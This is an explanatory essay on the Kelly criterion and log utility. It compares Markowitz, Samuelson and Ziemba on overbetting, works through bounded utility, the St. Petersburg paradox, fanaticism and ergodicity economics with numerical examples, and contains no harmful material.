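Markowitz's practical advice is more modest than either of his arguments. In another passage that Ziemba quotes, he says that a cautious investor should go no higher on the mean-variance frontier (the set of portfolios with the best expected return for each level of risk) than the portfolio that approximately maximizes expected log return. Going higher makes wealth fluctuate more from one period to the next and almost certainly does not make it grow faster over a long horizon. The investor may still choose a safer portfolio.

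In the stock example, E log R depends on the stake f only through f − f², which has the same value for f and 1 − f. Staking 25% and staking 75% therefore both give a geometric mean of about 1.19, but the smaller stake multiplies wealth by 1.75 or 0.81 each period, and the larger one by 3.25 or 0.44. For every stake above one half, there is a stake below one half that gives the same growth rate with smaller swings. For the all-stock portfolio, that stake is zero, which means holding only cash.

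Borrowing to invest has a similar limit. Peters (2009), who argues for maximizing growth without a utility function, models the growth rate as μ − σ²/2, where μ is the expected return and σ is the volatility. Doubling the leverage doubles the expected return above the interest rate but quadruples σ². Growth therefore peaks at some level of leverage, about 1.54 times the investor's own wealth in his example.

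Samuelson's theory gives the same limit to everyone with power utility and a relative risk aversion of at least 1. Harriet already stays below it, with two ninths of her wealth in the stock and a geometric mean of about 1.18 instead of 1.25. Markowitz's advice allows her to give up this growth for safety.

Tom exceeds the limit, and Ziemba calls this overbetting. In each period of this game, Tom's wealth is multiplied or divided by four with equal probability, so it will pass every level, high or low, again and again without reaching zero. Ziemba is therefore wrong to say that Tom will eventually go bankrupt. Tom accepts these swings for the chance of an enormous fortune at the end. Markowitz's advice is addressed to cautious investors, so it does not prove Tom wrong.

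In practice many investors stay well below the limit. Ziemba describes a stake that the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai took in the company Stewart Enterprises, with an estimated 80% chance of at least doubling the money within two years, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. Under the log rule, Pabrai would have invested 97.5% of his wealth. He invested 10%, and Ziemba thinks investing far less than 97.5% was sensible, partly because the probabilities could have been wrong and Pabrai had other opportunities.

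## Bounded utility, fanaticism and the choice of a utility function

Tom rejects the log rule for the sake of fortunes he will almost certainly never receive. The even-money bet that Kelly's gambler wins 60% of the time shows how extreme this attitude can be.

An agent with linear utility, who values every dollar equally, stakes everything each time. This multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 each round, more than any other stake would. After 100 rounds, the agent's expected wealth is about 83 million times its starting wealth. But the agent has money left only if it wins all 100 bets, and the probability of that is about 6.5 in 10²³.

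Under the log rule, the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth on each bet. The median result is 60 wins and 40 losses, which multiplies their wealth by 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5. Average final wealth is about 50 times the starting amount.

Philosophers call the linear agent's attitude fanaticism. A fanatic thinks that for any sure good, however large, and any chance, however small, there is some greater good that would be better to have at that chance than the sure good. No single round of this game looks fanatical, since a 60% chance of doubling your money isn't small, but the chance of winning every round becomes tiny over many rounds.

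In a footnote to his 1959 article, Latané made an exception for anyone who highly values a small and shrinking chance of a great gain. This exception covers Tom, but not Harriet, who finds the log rule too risky.

### The St. Petersburg game

The standard test for attitudes of this kind is a game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In its usual form, the player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. Yet the player wins only $2 half the time, and no more than $4 three quarters of the time.

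A linear agent would pay any price to play, but with no other wealth, Tom values the game at $5.83 and Dick at $4. As *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, their square roots double each time, and Tom will give up everything he owns to play.

This suggests another reply to Samuelson. If Tom would pay any price for a game that usually pays $16 or less, perhaps his preferences shouldn't count against the log rule. Markowitz had excluded people like Tom long before the dispute, when he assumed in *The Utility of Wealth* (1952) that utility is bounded above and below. He gave the St. Petersburg paradox as a reason for the upper bound. His assumption also excludes Harriet, whose utility has no lower bound.

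But it excludes Dick as well. To tempt him, the prizes must grow even faster, to about $7, $55, $2,981, $8.9 million and $79 trillion for the first five flips. The logarithms of these prizes double each time, so their expected logarithm is infinite. If Dick had $1 billion, he would pay all of it to play, although 15 times in 16 he would get back less than 1% of it.

At the other end of the scale, Dick is so averse to losing everything that he would turn down a free million dollars if it carried a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ risk of leaving him with nothing.

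Samuelson had used the St. Petersburg game in 1963 to argue against his colleague's reliance on the probability of coming out ahead. He noted that someone who plays the original game often enough will almost certainly end up ahead by any chosen amount, however high the price of each play. So a person who looks only at the probability of winning in the long run will pay any price to play, as the linear agent does.

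### When utility has both a floor and a ceiling

The utility function W/(1 + W), for example, has both limits, since it is 0 for someone with nothing and approaches 1 as wealth grows. In the 60% game, a bettor who follows the log rule almost certainly becomes rich eventually, so their expected utility tends to 1. No strategy can exceed 1, so the log rule's shortfall shrinks to zero.

The same is true of any fixed stake between zero and about 39%. Each has a positive expected log growth rate in this game, so each eventually brings expected utility as close to 1 as you like. The result therefore gives no special support to a 20% stake.

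Samuelson made this point in 1971, comparing strategies by the expected utility of final wealth. He accepted that the log rule could be the best fixed stake for some investors with bounded utility, but showed that no fixed stake is best overall. The best strategy usually takes more risk than the log rule when the investor is poor and less when rich.

Merton and Samuelson (1974), in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, introduced another measure, the "initial wealth equivalent", which expresses the difference between two strategies as a difference in starting wealth. In his later letters to Ziemba, Samuelson likewise described following the wrong strategy as throwing away part of your money at the start and investing the rest properly.

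The two measures can give very different impressions. Here is how two stakes compare after 1,000 rounds of the 60% game, for a bettor who starts with $1 and has utility W/(1 + W).

| Stake | Expected utility | Starting wealth needed to match the log rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (log rule) | 0.9989 | $1.00 |
| 10% | 0.99996 | About 2 cents |

The log rule yields less utility than staking 10% each time, but only by about a thousandth of the whole utility scale. Following it is still as bad as throwing away nearly 98% of the starting dollar and then staking 10% each time. As the game goes on, the difference in utility shrinks to nothing, while the equivalent loss of starting wealth keeps growing.

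These figures are consistent. The bettor prefers the 10% stake on either measure, and to switch to it would accept about a 1 in 1,000 chance of immediate ruin. They would also give up nearly all their starting money to switch, because a thousand favourable bets will probably make them rich anyway. Whether the log rule is "nearly optimal" here depends on whether you judge it by the small risk or the large sum.

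Goldman (1974), in *A negative report on the 'near optimality' of the max-expected-log policy*, also challenged the log rule for bounded utilities and long horizons. His article and Merton and Samuelson's appeared in the same issue of the Journal of Financial Economics, two years before Markowitz's. They could reply to Markowitz's argument because it had already circulated in a working paper that, judging by its number, dates from 1972.

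Growth rates are an even less demanding measure. In *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) compare a strategy that leaves a bettor with a fortune of 1 after n rounds with one that leaves e^√n. The two have the same long-run growth rate, although after 10,000 rounds the second fortune is more than 10⁴³ times the first. Breiman avoided this problem by comparing the fortunes themselves.

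### Can real prizes be large enough?

The mathematician Edward Thorp, who brought Kelly's rule to blackjack, defended log utility on the grounds that real prizes are bounded. This is a good answer for money. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (Levy, 2024) puts the world's total wealth at roughly $10¹⁵. If the St. Petersburg game can't pay more than that, even an agent with linear utility should pay only about $51 to play.

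The same limit shows how differently unbounded utility functions can behave. Suppose an agent can choose between $100 million for certain and a gamble that pays a much larger fortune with a one-in-a-million chance and $1 otherwise. The table gives the smallest fortune for which each agent would take the gamble.

| Utility of final wealth | Fortune needed |
|---|---|
| Linear | About $10¹⁴ |
| Square root | About $10²⁰ |
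| Logarithm | About $10^(8,000,000) |
| Bounded: W/(W + $1 million) | No fortune is large enough |

The linear agent would gamble for a tenth of the world's wealth. Dick is a fanatic in theory, but the prize he requires is a sum with eight million digits, which nobody can offer. A smallest unit of money similarly removes his fear of ruin. If losing everything leaves him with one cent, he will accept the free million dollars despite the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ risk.

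Levy uses such limits to argue for Markowitz's side. His first test is a gamble with a 1% chance of all the wealth in the world and a 99% chance of ending up with $1. An investor with Tom's utility function would give up the gamble only for about $100 billion for certain. Levy thinks that hardly anyone would prefer the gamble to a sure $10 million, which rules out a relative risk aversion below 0.75.

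In the second test, he offers equal chances of ending with one cent or all the wealth in the world. Anyone with relative risk aversion above 1.15 would rather have a sure dollar. Harriet values the gamble at two cents. Levy concludes that among investors with power utility, only those with relative risk aversion close to 1, the value for log utility, make choices that people could accept.

But his first test is awkward for log utility too. Dick values the 1% chance of owning the world at only $1.41, so he would take a sure $1.50 instead. It's hard to believe many people would do the same when gambling could leave them at most 50 cents worse off. Levy relies on introspection to decide which choices are unreasonable, and by that standard the better conclusion may be that no power utility function works over such an enormous range of wealth.

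Limits on money also don't help an agent who values things other than money. The economist Robert Aumann suggested that the prizes in a St. Petersburg game might be religious or aesthetic experiences, whose value has no obvious maximum. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the game because anyone offering it would be pretending to have an unlimited bank. But as *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson replied that even a slight chance that the offer is genuine gives it infinite expected utility, if utility has no upper limit.

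### What it costs to avoid fanaticism

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show why it is difficult to escape. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any extra life.

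This is much like staking everything in the 60% game, but with better odds at each step. Someone who wants to avoid the final ticket must refuse at least one exchange or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

An agent whose bounded utility is close enough to its upper bound will refuse a small additional risk, however large the possible gain. With the bounded function in the table, someone who has $100 billion would turn down any prize that came with a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing everything. That seems reasonable for a person's own money, but it's much harder to accept when the prize is lives saved, since the last million people matter to themselves as much as the first million did.

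Hayden Wilkinson, another philosopher, regards fanaticism as the lesser evil in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One difficulty he raises is that if the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of a new benefit depends on how much value already exists. Someone deciding whether to take a risk today might then need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An investor whose utility depends only on their own wealth doesn't have this problem.

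Continuity, a common axiom of expected utility theory, provides a more formal argument for bounded utility. It requires that if you prefer C to B and B to A, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2 and C be a St. Petersburg game with infinite expected utility. Any chance of C makes the mixture better than $2, and without C, you just get $1. No mixture is exactly as good as $2, so an agent who accepts the axiom for games like this must have bounded utility. Someone who finds unbounded value plausible may prefer to give up the axiom.

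Another option is to keep an unbounded utility function and ignore very small probabilities. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 ignores the chance of dying within a day, which the mortality tables of the time put at 1 in 10,189. One objection is that every order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability far below this threshold, yet one of them must occur.

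Buffon's rule has a further problem in the 60% game. Suppose a linear agent who follows the rule must commit in advance to a series of all-in bets. The chance of winning 18 in a row is just above 1 in 10,000, so the agent values that series at about 27 times the stake. The chance of winning 19 in a row is below the threshold, so the agent values the longer series at nothing. Yet after winning 18 bets, the agent would see a 60% chance of doubling its money and gladly make the nineteenth.

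The philosopher Nicholas Smith lets the threshold for ignoring probabilities vary from one decision to another, which deals with the problem of the pack of cards. He argues that ignoring tiny probabilities is permitted but not required, so his principle doesn't rule out paying a fortune to play the St. Petersburg game. Yoaav Isaacs found that Smith's principles can also lead an agent to take an arbitrarily large risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

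Lara Buchak's theory gives small probabilities less weight without ignoring them. For example, an agent might square the probability of a gain before multiplying it by the utility. An agent with linear utility who does this refuses to stake everything on the 60% bet even once, because 0.36 × 2 is 0.72, which is less than the 1 staked. But a large enough prize still makes up for any probability, however small, so Buchak also needs a threshold to deal with the St. Petersburg game.

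Linear utility is the simplest of these options, but someone who maximizes it accepts every favourable exchange and so faces near-certain ruin in the 60% game. Log utility avoids this with ordinary amounts of money, but it is no safer in principle if prizes can be large enough.

### A taste for risk or a policy for reaching a goal

An agent doesn't need log utility to bet cautiously. Kelly's gambler stakes 20% only for the sake of long-run growth, so, unlike Dick, he has no reason to stake 20% if only one bet remains.

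*Why Bet Kelly?* shows how cautious betting can follow from a goal with no risk aversion over most of its range. It assumes that each dollar is worth a fixed number of lives up to some maximum, and that any money beyond the maximum is worth nothing. It then works backwards from the end of a series of favourable bets to find what money is worth at the start.

As a small example with the 60% bet, suppose that each dollar up to $8 is worth one unit of utility and further dollars are worth nothing. With one bet left, someone with less than $4 should stake everything, so each extra dollar they have adds 1.2 units to their expected utility. Someone with between $4 and $8 should stake only enough to reach $8 if the bet wins, so each extra dollar adds 0.8 units.

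With two bets left, an extra dollar adds 1.44 units below $2, 0.96 units between $2 and $6, and 0.64 units between $6 and $8. An extra dollar is therefore worth less as wealth rises, even though each of the first eight dollars counts equally toward the goal. *Why Bet Kelly?* finds that with many more bets left, the resulting function looks surprisingly like a logarithm for a broad range of goals, although it still has a floor and a ceiling.

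This also illustrates Samuelson's result about bounded utility. With one bet left, someone with $1 stakes all of it, while someone with $7 stakes only $1. A true log investor would stake 20% in both cases.

Ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, goes further and tries to do without utility functions. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its average across many people at a given moment. Wealth in the 60% game is not ergodic, because if a very large number of people stake everything each round, their average wealth grows by 20% a round, but each of them eventually goes broke.

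Peters recommends judging a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow over time if they kept repeating it. The calculation depends on how gains accumulate. When they multiply, it gives the same choices as log utility, and when they add up, it gives the same choices as linear utility.

In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Ole Peters acknowledges that his solution is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's. He considers his reasoning better because it leaves no freedom to choose a utility function, which he thinks people can abuse to justify reckless behaviour.

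The debate over Peters's ergodicity argument repeats Samuelson's dispute with the log rule's supporters, since someone who plays only a hundred rounds still has to decide how much a small chance of a fortune is worth. The economists Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang defended expected utility against Peters in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem* (2020). Expected utility theory applies to a single choice, so it does not have to assume that the average across people equals the average over time.

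Peters's approach predicts that people will act as if they have log utility when gambles multiply their wealth and linear utility when gambles add to it. A fixed taste for risk does not predict this change. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* describes an experiment in which the same people faced both kinds of gamble, and their choices were close to what Peters's approach predicts.

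This is evidence that people adjust their betting to the kind of game they are playing. It is less clear that they were maximizing growth for its own sake, because someone who wanted a good chance of a large final payout would have adjusted in much the same way. The experiment also doesn't show that Tom is wrong to want something else.
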